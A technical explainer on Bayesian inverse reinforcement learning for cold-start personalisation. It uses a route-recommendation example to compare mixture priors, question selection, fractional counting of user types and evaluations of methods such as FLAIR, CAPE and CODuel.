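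This does not contradict the proof. Ramachandran and Amir showed that the mean is best on average over all the rewards the posterior still allows, so it can do worse for one particular true reward, as in the example. Their result also holds only if the posterior is right. The expert in the example never makes a mistake, but the Boltzmann model assumes some mistakes, so it keeps too much weight on rewards that would make the expert's choices wrong. In Choi and Kim's larger tests, on grids of up to 1,024 cells, the most probable reward gave better policies than the mean in all four comparisons that used the true prior. These experts were also optimal, and the sampling used to estimate the mean may not have converged.

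Ramachandran and Amir make the opposite complaint, that the most probable reward is unrepresentative when the posterior has several peaks. A set of known types is the extreme case, since every peak is a single point. Hard assignment picks the highest peak, which after one quiet choice means ignoring 42% of the probability. For a new user with few demonstrations, the mean reward is the better one to act on, provided the rewards share a scale and the system keeps each type's weight for the next update.

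### The weighted average of 2011

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested planning for this merged reward, the average of the cluster rewards weighted by their probabilities, on a simulated highway with three lanes and an off-road strip on each side. A human driver imitated four styles: one avoided collisions and the off-road strips, one avoided only collisions, one hit every car but stayed on the road, and one hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road. The algorithm sorted these trajectories into six clusters. The new driver avoided collisions and didn't mind going off-road. Given ten seconds to two minutes of the new driver's data, the merged reward led to better driving, by that driver's own standards, than either learning from the new trajectory alone or pooling all the data as if one person had produced it. This supports borrowing from earlier users, but the test used only one new driver,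 whose style was already in the data.

The cluster probabilities add up to one, so the method gives a new type no probability. This hardly matters for ordinary users of the route app. After one quiet choice, the method gives type A 58.6% and type B 41.4%, and the merged d is −0.24 instead of −0.22. It does matter for a user who chose the quiet route on ten daylight trips and the fast one on ten trips after dark. The odds between A and B stay at 85 to 15, so the merged d stays at −0.97, and the app would recommend the fast route on every daylight trip, whether after 20 choices or 2,000. Choi and Kim's 2012 formula adds the missing term for a new type. With a base distribution that allows separate rates for day and night, the new type has over 99.9% of the weight after those 20 choices, and the mean reward favours the quiet route in daylight.

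### When one mistake costs more than the other

The two possible wrong recommendations may not be equally bad. A type A user sent along the quiet route loses a few minutes. A type B user sent along a dual carriageway may delete the app, which is a cost that a reward learned from route choices doesn't contain. Let C_fast be the cost of recommending the fast route to someone who would have chosen the quiet one, and C_quiet the cost of the opposite error. The app should recommend the quiet route when

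P(quiet next) × C_fast > P(fast next) × C_quiet

With equal costs, the app recommends the more probable route. After one quiet choice, the mixture gives the quiet route a probability of 45% and the fast route 55%, so the app switches to the quiet route once C_fast is more than 1.21 times C_quiet. Hard assignment gives 20% and 80%, so the app switches only once C_fast is more than 4 times C_quiet.

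| Quiet choices in a row | P(quiet next), hard | P(quiet next), mixture | Cost ratio for switching, hard | Cost ratio for switching, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 29% | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 20% | 45% | 4.0 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 80% | 65% | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 80% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Hard assignment keeps recommending the fast option after the user's first quiet choice and switches to the quiet option after the second. When the mixture switches depends on how bad each error is. If a wrong fast recommendation is twice as bad as a wrong quiet one, the mixture switches after one quiet choice. If it is a third as bad, the mixture does not switch until the fourth trip. Hard assignment switches after two quiet choices in both cases because it treats the inferred type as certain, so it switches too late in the first case and too early in the second.

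*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) seeks a policy that is close to the best one with high probability, because a good expected return may not be enough where safety is at stake. After the newcomer makes one quiet choice, the fast route is better for them with probability 58%. After three quiet choices, the quiet route is better with probability 92%. An app that required 90% certainty would need more evidence in the first case but could act in the second.

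Another approach optimises the worst cases. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies that maximise the average return over the posterior with policies that maximise the average over its worst 10%. In the route app, a worst-case rule's choice depends on which route's reward is set to zero. If the app sets every type's reward for the fast route to zero, the fast route has no bad cases, so the rule picks it. If the app sets the quiet route to zero instead, the rule picks that one. Both conventions fit the data equally well, because choices reveal only differences in reward. Ranking routes by mean reward avoids this problem, because adding a constant to one type's rewards raises every route's mean by the same amount. The worst-case rule also avoids it if the app measures each type's loss against that type's best route. The rule then picks the compromise route,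 whose largest loss is 0.39, compared with 1.39 for each of the others.

### What to ask next

A question can sharpen the weights before the app has to act. The usual measure of a question's worth is the expected information gain, the average drop in uncertainty that its answer will bring. Uncertainty over the K + 1 hypotheses is their entropy:

H(w) = −Σ_k w_k log₂ w_k

This is zero when one hypothesis has all the weight and largest when all are equally likely. For a question x with possible answers y,

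EIG(x) = H(w) − Σ_y P(y | x) H(w | x, y)

where P(y | x) is the mixture's prediction of the answer and H(w | x, y) is the entropy after hearing it. The gain is largest for questions that the hypotheses answer differently. A simpler rule asks whatever question has the least predictable answer, but it can waste questions. If every type picks the left or right pavement at random, nothing is harder to predict, and the answer says nothing about the type.

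Before the newcomer has made any choices, the three weights have an entropy of 0.68 bits. Asking the newcomer to choose between the fast and the quiet route removes 0.147 bits on average. A second question offers a choice between a flat route and a faster, quieter route that climbs a hill. Types A and B both take the hill 90% of the time. A new type's rate is unknown, so its first answer is equally likely to be either route. This question removes 0.007 bits on average, a twentieth as much, so a system that maximises information gain would not ask it.

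Ranking the questions by total information gain is right for finding out which hypothesis holds, but wrong for finding out whether the newcomer is a new type. For that, the speed question is worth 0.0014 bits and the hill question 0.0072, about five times as much. The speed question mostly separates A from B, and a new type could plausibly give either answer. The hill question can't separate A from B, so anything it reveals is about a new type. The speed question has the higher total information gain because a new type starts with only 1% of the weight. The hill question overtakes it only after five quiet choices in a row, when A is nearly ruled out.

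If the newcomer gives the surprising answer to the hill question and takes the flat route, the weight on a new type rises from 1.0% to 4.8%. A second flat answer to the same kind of question raises it to 25%, and a third to 71%. After three choices between speed and quiet, it is at most 2.9%. Three flat answers are enough because their likelihood is 0.1% under both known types and 1/4 under a new one. If the three questions concerned unrelated features, each with its own unknown rate, the likelihood under a new type would be 1/8 and its weight 56%. Repeating a question therefore gives stronger evidence in the formula, but a real person may simply repeat their previous answer.

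An expected answer lowers the weight on a new type only slightly, from 1.0% to 0.6%. Since 90% of known-type users give that answer, most of these questions will seem wasted. An app that wants to find new types has to choose to use some questions for this, for example by multiplying the information gained about whether the user's type is new or known by a factor that reflects how badly a new-type user fares when assigned to a known type. The information formula doesn't determine this choice.

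### What a question costs

Information is useful to the app only if it changes a recommendation. At the start, d̄ = −0.96 and the app recommends the fast route. One quiet answer raises d̄ to −0.22, which doesn't change the recommendation. A single question therefore can't improve the next recommendation, despite its 0.147 bits of information, and an app that looked only one question ahead would never ask. Two quiet answers raise d̄ to 0.68, which does change the recommendation. This happens 13% of the time, so being able to ask twice gains an average of 0.13 × 0.68 = 0.09 per later trip. The app can stop if the first answer is "fast", so it asks 1.3 questions on average. If it will then recommend routes for ten trips without learning more, asking is worthwhile as long as each question annoys the user by less than 0.70, about half of what a type B user loses on one wrong route. With one trip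 to come, the limit is 0.07.

This is why asking suits services that people return to. Rosman and colleagues built their method for visitors who may soon leave. It asks no separate questions and instead learns from how well each chosen policy works. The route app can also learn without separate questions when it shows both routes and lets people choose. It needs to ask only when it picks the route itself or when ordinary trips never include the informative comparison.

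Questions can also make the result worse. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* cites a large evaluation in which 29% of language models' attempts to find out a user's preferences led to answers that suited the user less than a generic one. The paper's system, CAPE, first learns from complete profiles of earlier users how preferences go together, for example that people who dislike a conversational tone tend to want formal definitions. For a new user, it updates a probability distribution by Bayes' rule after each answer, asks the question with the most information gain, and predicts the preferences it never asked about. A separate language model then writes an answer to fit the predicted profile. The main results come from a linear regression with about 12,000 parameters, not from the version with a fixed number of user types.

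CAPE was tested on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, with 50 simulated users for each problem. Each user cared about two to four of the 15 preferences that CAPE could ask about, and the system could ask five questions. On a scale where a generic answer scores 0 and an answer written with full knowledge of the user scores 100, CAPE averaged 80.8%, against 68.5% for an 8-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. CAPE needed 2.5 times fewer questions than the trained model to reach the same quality on the mathematical problems, and 7 times fewer on the medical ones. On the social and common-sense problems, the trained model did worse after 15 questions than CAPE did after one.

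Most of this advantage comes from knowing the population. Assuming everyone has the average preferences, without asking any questions, scored a mean of 75.5% across the four sets and beat the trained model on three of them. CAPE's five questions added about five points. Choosing the questions adaptively instead of at random saved about one question in six. The average was a strong starting point in the paper's own test, although the paper argues that an answer fitted to the average fails people who differ from it.

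These figures are weak evidence of how well the method handles new types. The test left out preferences held by fewer than three users, which are the kind an unusual new user would have. The simulated users also answered consistently, which the paper acknowledges real people may not. For the route app, the lesson is to ask few questions, expect modest gains for typical users, and not take a good average score as evidence that the system serves unusual users.

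### When there are no earlier users to borrow from

CAPE needs complete profiles from earlier users, which a new service doesn't have. *Agentic-Priors* uses a language model instead. The model reads a description of the choice and any available information about the user, then estimates the trade-offs in money or ratings. The method converts these estimates into the mean of a normal prior over rewards and updates this prior with Bayes' rule as it observes real choices.

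The paper tested this on seven datasets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, with 100 test users from each. Before any choices were observed, the language model's prior predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed prior. The largest gain was on trips recorded in London, from 22% to 62%. But on that dataset and two others, a single observed choice closed the gap in accuracy. A model fitted to earlier users' choices was even more accurate on nearly every dataset, reaching 78% on the London trips. By a stricter measure, which also penalises misplaced confidence, the language model's prior was about as good as data from 6 to 40 surveyed users.

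The route app has 100 users, so it has little reason to replace its type counts with a language model's guess. A guess would be more useful in the base distribution. The 100 users fall into only two types, which are just two draws from that distribution and so give little evidence about what a third type might want. A language model's training text may have included descriptions of people who avoid hills or dark streets. The paper does not test this use, and its priors describe typical users, not unseen types.

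The spread of the prior would need special care. In the paper, the model gave a plausible range around each figure, but these ranges had to be made about 16 times wider before learning was as fast as with a fixed-spread prior. Asking the model several times and using the variation between its answers also produced a prior that was far too narrow. With a base distribution that narrow, nearly every new type would be close to the model's idea of an average person, and a newcomer who wanted something else would look improbable under every hypothesis.

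## Recording the user and deciding when to add a type

After serving the newcomer, the route app has to store what it learned. It can add the newcomer to a known type, raising that type's count and using the newcomer's choices to adjust its reward. It can also open a new type, or regroup all users based on their choices. This decision sets the prior weights for the next newcomer.

### How filing each user under one type distorts the counts

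Suppose that 200 more people arrive, in the same proportions as before, and each makes one choice. Type A is more probable than type B after either choice, by 57.6% to 40.7% after a quiet one and by 95.1% to 4.2% after a fast one. With hard assignment, the app therefore files all 200 people under type A, although about 30 of them belong to type B. Type A's count rises from 85 to 285 while type B's stays at 15, so type B's recorded share falls from 15% to 5%.

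The distorted counts then affect users who provide more evidence. Two quiet choices multiply the odds of type B over type A by 16. With the original counts, that gave type B a weight of 72%. With counts of 285 for A and 15 for B, A leads by 53% to 45%, so the app no longer recognises a type B user from two quiet choices. The two types tie when A's count reaches 240, after 155 of these arrivals. Three quiet choices still identify type B at 285 to 15, but would only produce a tie after 875 such arrivals.

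The estimated rewards drift as well. If the 85 earlier type A users made three choices each, they made 255 choices, 20% of them quiet. Adding the newcomers' 200 choices, 29% of them quiet, raises type A's estimated quiet rate to 24%. Type A now explains quiet choices better than it should, so its weight after two quiet choices rises from 53% to 62%. The app treats each of its guesses as an observation, so early guesses make later ones more likely to agree with them.

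### Fractional counts

Soft assignment avoids this by adding each newcomer's posterior weights to the counts. Write π_k for type k's current share and w_k(y) for its posterior weight after the demonstrations y. Averaged over everything a newcomer might do, the addition to type k is

Σ_y P(y) w_k(y) = Σ_y P(y) × π_k P(y | k) / P(y) = π_k

Each type therefore grows, on average, in proportion to its current share. If the new type is left out, 29% of newcomers choose the quiet route and add 0.414 each to type B's weight, and 71% choose the fast route and add 0.042 each, which averages 0.15. The weights also preserve the rewards. Over 200 arrivals, type B gains 30 users' worth of weight, 24 of it from quiet choices, so its rate of quiet choices stays at 80%.

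Recording only users whose type is nearly certain can skew the records toward one type. Brunskill and Li (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar rule for a learner that faces a sequence of tasks. The learner groups an initial batch of tasks, then adds a later task's data to a group only after ruling out every other group. Their guarantee requires every task to run long enough to identify its group, but in the app, a 90% cut-off would admit everyone who made one fast choice and nobody who made one quiet choice, so all the recorded newcomers would go to type A.

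| How the app records the 200 newcomers | Type A | Type B | Weight on B after two quiet choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable type | 285 | 15 | 45% |
| Most probable type, if at least 90% certain | 227 | 15 | 50% |
| Fractional counts, on average | 254 | 45 | 73% |
| True types, if the app knew them | 255 | 45 | 73% |

Fractional counts preserve the shares only if the model is right, and they correct a wrong share slowly. Suppose that 30% of the 200 newcomers are type B, perhaps because the app has become popular with walkers. Type B should have 25% of all 300 users, but the fractional counts give it between 18% and 19%, because a single choice is weak evidence and most of each posterior weight comes from the old counts. The correction also depends on keeping fixed the rate at which each type chooses the quiet route. If the app re-estimates those rates too, more quiet choices could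 mean either more type B users or the same types choosing the quiet route more often.

### Why arrival order matters

Suppose two users arrive one after the other and each splits 20 choices evenly. The app gives the first a 19% chance of being a new type. It stores this weight along with what the choices suggest about the new type's rate, so it gives the second a 26% chance. A full Bayesian calculation gives both 26% regardless of order, because each user's choices are evidence about the other.

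Fortini and Petrone (2019), in *Quasi-Bayes properties of a procedure for sequential learning in mixture models*, set out the one-pass and exact formulas. For N users, they amount to two ways of counting a type's members:

one pass: n_k = Σ_i P(user i has type k | D_i and the counts when user i arrived)

exact: n_k = Σ_i P(user i has type k | D_1, …, D_N)

The one-pass sum never changes a user's membership once recorded, while the exact sum recalculates every membership whenever anyone arrives. The Chinese restaurant process and the exact sum both give a grouping the same probability regardless of the order in which users arrive. The dependence on order comes entirely from fixing each membership early, and hard assignment makes it worse. A newcomer with two quiet choices is assigned to B if they arrive before the 200 single-choice users and to A if they arrive after them.

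The one-pass method still has useful guarantees. Adrian Smith and Udi Makov proposed it in 1978 for types whose behaviour is already known, and proved that the estimated share of each type converges to the true one. Fortini and Petrone show that, given the users so far, it makes the same prediction for the next user as for any later one, so its predictions don't drift on average. The order in which users arrive also matters less as more of them arrive. Smaller updates reduce the effect of order but slow learning.

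The method is less suited to creating types. Michael Newton and his collaborators extended it to an unlimited range of possibilities, where the stored distribution no longer has to consist of separate types. Fortini and Petrone prove that, under fairly mild conditions, this distribution converges to a smooth one in which no two users have exactly the same reward. An app that needs shared types has to create them in a separate step.

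Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Streaming Inference for Infinite Non-Stationary Clustering*, describe a version that does keep separate types. It replaces each count with a running sum of membership probabilities and multiplies α by the probability that the next type on the list does not exist yet. They simulated 3,600 datasets of 1,000 observations and compared their method with seven others, four of which could revisit the data. Their one-pass method was competitive with the others when the population was stable and did better when the population changed over time. It also did better when the groups were easier to tell apart, so these results may not carry over to users who make one choice each.

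Arrival order should sometimes affect the prior, as when the 15 type B users are the 15 latest arrivals. Schaeffer and colleagues' method can let old counts fade. If each user's contribution halves with every 50 later arrivals, type B's prior weight rises from 14.9% to 24.6%. The faded counts never total more than about 72 users, so a new type's prior weight never falls below 1.4%. Fading suits a service whose audience changes, but it discards good data if the audience is stable.

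### When to go back over everyone

After one choice each, no newcomer's probability of belonging to a new type exceeds 1.7%, so hard assignment never adds one. But under the rule's prior, 200 newcomers should include 1.1 new types on average, with a one-in-three chance of none. A new type is therefore likely to be among them, but one choice per user isn't enough to identify who belongs to it.

Grouping all the users again can reveal a new type, because the choices of similar users together give more evidence for it. The table gives the exact probability that any one of several users has a new type when each has split 20 choices evenly.

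| Number of evenly split users | Probability that any one of them has a new type |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 49% |
| 5 | 62% |

An app that assigns users one at a time to their most probable type would give each of the five about 19% and put them all in type A. Their choices would then raise type A's quiet rate, making the next evenly split user look more like type A.

Rajasekaran and colleagues revise the groups in repeated passes through all the demonstrations. For each demonstration, their algorithm subtracts its membership from the counts, recalculates its weights, resamples them to remove tiny probabilities, and adds the result back. It then improves each type's reward by one small step instead of solving the whole learning problem on each pass. On 50 simulated drives on a grid, 25 aggressive and 25 evasive, it started with many groups and reached the correct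 two in fewer than 20 passes. A version fixed at two groups often put every drive into one and stayed there. Creating and removing groups helped the algorithm escape from a poor early grouping.

One compromise is to use fractional counts between visits and regroup from time to time. In *Clustering Markov Decision Processes For Continual Transfer*, Mahmud, Hawasly and colleagues (2013) regroup a learner's past tasks at fixed intervals. They measure the distance between two tasks by how much reward the learner loses when it uses one task's best policy in the other. They then keep a few representative policies, because trying too many old ones on a new task wastes time. The learner can always learn from scratch instead, which limits the harm if no old policy fits. In the route app, a type that chooses the quiet route 70% of the time would have the same best route as type B, so by this measure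 the two could share a stored policy, though merging their counts would make predictions worse.

The app could also regroup users once their combined weight on "new" is large enough. It can count each newcomer's weight on a new type even if it assigns that person to an existing one. These weights add up to about 1.1 over 200 ordinary single-choice arrivals, but five evenly split users add 0.93, so a sum that grows much faster than the prior predicts is a good reason to check the groups again.

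### A threshold instead of a probability

Two papers on teaching robots by demonstration skip the counts altogether. Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay (2022), in *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, introduced a method called DMSRD, and Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, developed it into FLAIR. Both store "strategies", each with its own policy and reward, plus a task reward that all strategies share. When a demonstration arrives, FLAIR proceeds as follows:

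1. It tries to imitate the demonstration with a blend of the stored policies. In each situation s, the robot takes a weighted average of the actions that the policies suggest, a = Σ_j w_j a_j with a_j ∼ π_j(s). The weights are non-negative and add up to one.
2. It tries up to 2,000 random sets of weights in a simulator and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the situations in the demonstration and those that each blend reaches.
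3. If a blend's divergence is below a threshold ε, it accepts the blend and stores its weights without adding a strategy.
4. Otherwise it trains a new reward and policy on the demonstration alone. It keeps whichever has the lower divergence, the new policy or the best blend. A new policy that wins becomes a stored strategy.

After each demonstration, FLAIR also updates the rewards. It aims to make a blended demonstration with a weight of 0.3 on a strategy 30% as probable under that strategy's reward as the demonstration that founded that strategy. This resembles a fractional count, since a user who matches no strategy exactly can still improve several of them.

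Without counts, popular strategies have no advantage, and the drift towards type A can't happen. But the order in which users arrive still affects which strategies are stored. In FLAIR's table tennis example, users demonstrate a topspin strike, a slice and a push, in that order, and FLAIR models the push as a blend of the other two. If the push came first, FLAIR would store it as a strategy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that unrepresentative early demonstrations can impair the system, and they suggest using later strategies to explain earlier users.

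The threshold also doesn't depend on the number of choices observed. In the route app, the closest blend to a user who always chooses the quiet route is pure type B, and the divergence is ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 per choice, whether the user has made three choices or thirty. With ε = 0.2, the app would train a new strategy for the 51% of type B newcomers who choose the quiet route three times in a row, and that strategy would always fit their choices better than the blend. With ε = 0.3, the app would never recognise an always-quiet user as new. The marginal likelihood does take the number of choices into account. Ignoring the number of choices mattered less for FLAIR, whose demonstrations were hundreds of steps long. Chen and colleagues set ε by trial, at 1, 8 and 40 for three simulated tasks.

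The reported area under the ROC curve for the threshold ε is 0.92 on Inverted Pendulum, a simulated balancing task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. The test counted a decision as correct if it matched whether a newly trained policy beat the best blend. The result therefore shows that ε is a good shortcut for deciding when to run the compute-heavy comparison in step 4, but it doesn't measure how well FLAIR recognises people with new preferences.

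A larger test used 100 demonstrations, five from prototype policies and 95 from random blends of those policies. FLAIR learned 17 strategies on Inverted Pendulum, 10 on a simulated moon landing and 6 on a simulated two-legged walker. In a similar test that put the five prototypes first, DMSRD learned five strategies in one trial and nine in the other. Both methods stored far fewer strategies than demonstrations, but FLAIR's 17 is more than three times the five needed.

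The test with people used a real table tennis robot. One person demonstrated four strikes, which became the stored policies. Then 28 students learned the four strikes, chose the one they preferred and demonstrated it five times. FLAIR picked the best match for each student from 20 ready-made blends, and the students rated the robot without knowing which method had produced each strike.

| Students' average rating | Best blend | Worst blend | Learned from scratch |
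|---|---|---|---|
| Performing the task (16–80) | 66.9 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Matching the student's style (24–120) | 96.6 | 70.3 | 90.0 |

Blends clearly helped the robot hit the ball well, and they matched the students' styles slightly better than a policy trained on each student's own demonstrations with 20 practice runs. But the study had no step for adding a strategy, and students who had just practised the four strikes probably chose something close to those four.

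Later work on robots that learn tasks in sequence also reuses stored skills. *LiMoDE* (2026), for example, keeps a small network for each earlier task and learns how to combine them. It starts a new network for every new task, whereas a service with many users has to decide whether a new one is needed.

### A blend of known types or a new type

In the route app, any quiet rate between 20% and 80% can be a blend of types A and B. The evenly split user is an equal blend, so a threshold rule would never add a new type for this person. An equal blend means that the user's preferences lie halfway between the two types, whereas the posterior weights are the probabilities that the user belongs entirely to each type. After 20 evenly split choices, weights of 69% on A and 12% on B mean that the user probably belongs to type A.

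The 20 choices barely distinguish a blend of A and B from a new type. If every blend is equally likely, the choices are 1.7 times as probable under a blend as under a new type whose rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The decision therefore depends mostly on the prior weight the app gives each explanation. Both predict that the user will keep splitting choices about evenly, so the decision doesn't affect the prediction for the next choice between the same two routes.

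The difference appears in other situations. Types A and B take the hill route equally often, and so does any blend of them, so answers choosing the flat route count against a blend as strongly as against either type. A blend with fixed weights also can't explain someone who takes the quiet route by day and the fast one after dark.

Blending actions can fail where blending preferences would not. If one driver passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, averaging their steering would drive the car into it. FLAIR should detect such a blend by its high divergence from the demonstration and train a new policy, but the demonstrator may only have wanted a mixture of speed and caution.

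*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) instead assumes that people demonstrate the same task with different levels of expertise. It gives each person a consistency parameter and tries to recover one optimal policy from everyone's data. A system built this way would record the evenly split user as less reliable and store no new preference, which would be a mistake if the user really is indifferent to speed and noise.

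Records from many users can help show whether a blend of A and B should become its own type, which one user's choices can't. If the blends that fit different people are spread evenly between A and B, preferences probably vary continuously, and storing each person's weights is enough. If many of them cluster near an equal blend, the app should make that blend a type, so that the next user who fits it can start with a prior weight based on how common the preference is. FLAIR stores the weights but never groups them, so it can imitate each of these users but must search for the same blend every time.

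## Testing whether earlier users' data helps a newcomer

Storing and regrouping earlier users' data is worthwhile only if it serves newcomers better than their own few choices would. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually measure this with the expected value difference (EVD), the value a person loses when a system acts on the learned reward instead of the true one:

EVD = |V*(r_true) − V(π_learned; r_true)|

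Here V*(r_true) is the highest value achievable under the true reward, and π_learned is the best policy for the learned reward. In the route app, the EVD is 0 if the app recommends the route the user prefers, and 1.39 if it recommends the other route to a type A or type B user.

### What a fair test needs

The most important comparison is with a learner that has only the newcomer's own choices. In the route app, this learner would recommend whichever route the newcomer has taken more often. After three choices, it would be wrong for 10.4% of newcomers of either type, giving an average EVD of 0.144. The app that also uses earlier users' data recommends the quiet route only after three quiet choices in a row. Its average EVD is 0.111, which is 23% lower.

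That average combines a gain for one group with a loss for the other. Borrowing lowers the EVD of type A newcomers from 0.144 to 0.011 but raises that of type B newcomers to 0.68. A test should therefore report the result for each group as well as the average.

The people in the test should be new to both the system and its designers, who might otherwise choose α and other settings to suit them. Some should belong to a type missing from the earlier data, because a test with only familiar types can't show whether allowing for a new one helps. The test also needs a control population whose members have unrelated rewards. There, the system can at best match a learner that uses no data from earlier users, and any shortfall shows how much it loses by finding groups that don't exist.

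### The 2012 highway test

Choi and Kim compared their method with learning from each trajectory separately and with clustering with a fixed maximum number of groups. One test used a simulated three-lane highway with three invented drivers. Two drove fast and avoided collisions, one in the left lane and the other in the right, and the third drove more slowly and hit other cars on purpose. Each driver supplied three trajectories of 40 steps. One of the three, chosen at random, then acted as the newcomer and supplied 20 more trajectories. The table gives averages over ten sets of data.

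| Method | Groups found among 3 drivers | EVD, earlier drivers | EVD, new driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trajectory alone | – | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Clustering, at most 3 groups | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| Clustering, at most 6 groups | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Choi and Kim, uniform prior on rewards | 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Choi and Kim, normal prior on rewards | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Borrowing earlier drivers' data lowered the new driver's EVD by 22–27% compared with learning alone. The gain is two to three times the standard errors, which are about 0.04. Clustering with at most three groups did about ten times worse than learning alone, even though there were three true groups. It found only 2.2 groups on average, so it often merged drivers with different goals.

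The test leaves out the hardest cases. Every newcomer was a known driver, so giving some weight to a new type could only do harm. The paper also doesn't specify whether the method scored the newcomer's 20 trajectories together, so it's unclear how scarce the data were. If it did, it had 800 steps from the newcomer, more than twice as many as from all the earlier drivers combined. If it scored each trajectory separately, each estimate used 40 steps, still far more data than three choices between two routes.

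Choi and Kim also tested grouping on an 8 × 8 grid with three random reward functions, varying the number of trajectories for each function. With few trajectories, the method grouped them poorly and did no better than learning from each trajectory alone. It did better as the number of trajectories grew, so a service with few earlier users may not have enough data to help a newcomer much. For the Mario Bros. players, the researchers built software that displays the probability that a player belongs to each known group or to a new one. They demonstrated it in a video but didn't measure how often it was right.

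### A test against a learner that borrows nothing

Puech and colleagues' test of their tutoring chatbot meets most of these requirements. Each student is simulated from a written description, arrives once and asks 24 mathematics questions. For each question, the system shows two answers, each in a different one of six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs, worked examples or guiding questions, and the student picks the better answer.

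Their system, CODuel, starts each new student from a prior over preferences θ, which after n completed sessions is

Π_n = λ_n N(0, v₀I) + (1 − λ_n) Σ_k π_k N(μ_k, Σ_k)

λ_n = max{λ_fit, α/(α + n)}

Each group k is a bell curve with its own average μ_k, spread Σ_k and share π_k of the earlier students. The first term is a broad bell curve centred on having no preference between styles, and it represents students unlike any earlier one. Its weight λ_n is the larger of λ_fit, the weight that best fits the earlier students, and α/(α + n), the prior weight of a new type in the Chinese restaurant process. If the groups account for all earlier students, group k gets weight n_k/(n + α), as in the predictive rule, but with fractional counts n_k.

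Members of a group in CODuel can differ from one another, unlike users of the same type in the route app. CODuel also uses α = 20, which keeps at least 16.7% of the weight on the broad curve after 100 students and 5.4% after 350. The researchers set the width of this curve from the preferences of a separate set of students. By our calculation, fewer than 3% of the students it describes would choose one of two styles more than 90% of the time when both suit the question equally well. The curve therefore avoids the problem with very wide priors.

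CODuel refits the groups to all completed sessions after each student leaves. It adds a group when the broad curve explains some session better than any existing group, and it drops a group whose fractional memberships add up to less than one student. During a session, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each choice.

CODuel also has a safeguard called an evidence gate. For every student, it runs the learner that borrows alongside one that starts from the broad curve and uses only that student's choices. Both predict each choice y_t before it happens, and CODuel adds up the difference:

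ℓ_i = Σ_t log [P_borrow(y_t) / P_alone(y_t)]

The borrowing learner may choose which answers to show only if at least eight sessions are complete and the average of ℓ_i is more than half a standard error above zero. Otherwise, the learner that borrows nothing chooses them.

In the route app, with three choices per user, ℓ averages 0.18 over 100 users, with a standard error of 0.05, so the gate would be open. But ℓ averages +0.34 for type A users and −0.74 for type B users. The gate protects against borrowing that hurts on average, so it can stay open while borrowing hurts a minority of users, here type B.

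Puech and colleagues measured regret, which for each question adds the shortfalls of both displayed answers from the student's best one:

regret = 2U(best) − U(first answer) − U(second answer)

Some regret is unavoidable because the two answers must differ, so they counted only the excess over that minimum. They converted this excess to a scale on which showing random pairs scores 0 and having no excess regret scores 100. They settled on the design using one set of students and tested it on three others, each with 350 arrivals and new questions. In one test set, eight new student descriptions recurred 43 or 44 times each. In another, every student had a different combination of seven traits, such as preferred length and tone. The last set also gave each student two quirks, such as a dislike of numbered lists.

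| Method | Eight recurring students | 350 trait combinations | 350 combinations with quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Meta-TS (population average) | 23 | 34 | 35 |
| HierTS (population average) | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best linear rule for each student, in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

Across all students, including the first, who had no earlier students' data to use, CODuel had 23–26% less excess regret than learning from each student's data alone. The reduction was 14–16% over the first quarter of arrivals and 27–31% over the last quarter. With 24 choices per student, changing α to 5 or 50 moved the scores by at most one point.

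Meta-TS and HierTS model students as varying around a common average, which they learn from earlier sessions. They did better than learning about each student from scratch when students were random combinations of traits, but worse with the eight recurring students. Those students differed more from one another, so a prior centred on their average suited few of them.

A session of 24 questions is long for a cold start. The researchers also tested sessions as short as three questions, though on the same students they had used to choose CODuel's settings. Borrowing still removed 28–34% of the excess regret of learning alone, but less when sessions had three or six questions and the choices were also made much noisier. The three-question sessions are the closest any of these tests comes to a newcomer with three choices.

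The first control population was a numerical simulation that drew each user's preferences independently from a broad bell curve. The second used the tutoring data but shuffled the teaching-style labels separately for each student, so that one student's taste for proofs could look like another's taste for analogies. CODuel stayed within 1% of learning alone on both. Without its gate, excess regret rose by 13% in the simulation and by less than 1% with the shuffled labels. In the simulation, every other method that shared data between users had 48% to 207% more excess regret than learning alone.

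The gate does little harm where borrowing works, since removing it changed excess regret by at most 1.5% on the three test sets. So it is worth having, although its benefit appeared in only one artificial population.

CODuel's score also varied between the eight recurring students, from 29 for one retaking a course to 61 for a humanities graduate. It beat CoLSTIM, another method that learns only from the student's own choices, for all eight. But the eight groups were almost the same size, so this result doesn't show how borrowing affects a group that makes up 15% of users.

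### Discrete types or continuous variation

CODuel's prior divides students into several groups, but most of its advantage may come from describing how widely students vary, which doesn't require groups. Puech and colleagues tested this by replacing the groups with a single bell curve whose average and spread they learned from earlier students. They also tried a single group with almost no spread. The table gives the change in excess regret relative to the full CODuel.

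| Replacement for the groups | Eight recurring students | 350 trait combinations | 350 combinations with quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bell curve with learned spread | +7.0% | −2.2% | −2.4% |
| One group with almost no spread | +30.0% | +9.4% | +11.8% |

On the students used for design, the single bell curve and the groups differed by only 0.3%. On the test sets, the groups helped when a few kinds of student kept returning and hurt slightly when every student had a different combination of traits. These differences were small compared with the drop in performance from ignoring the spread.

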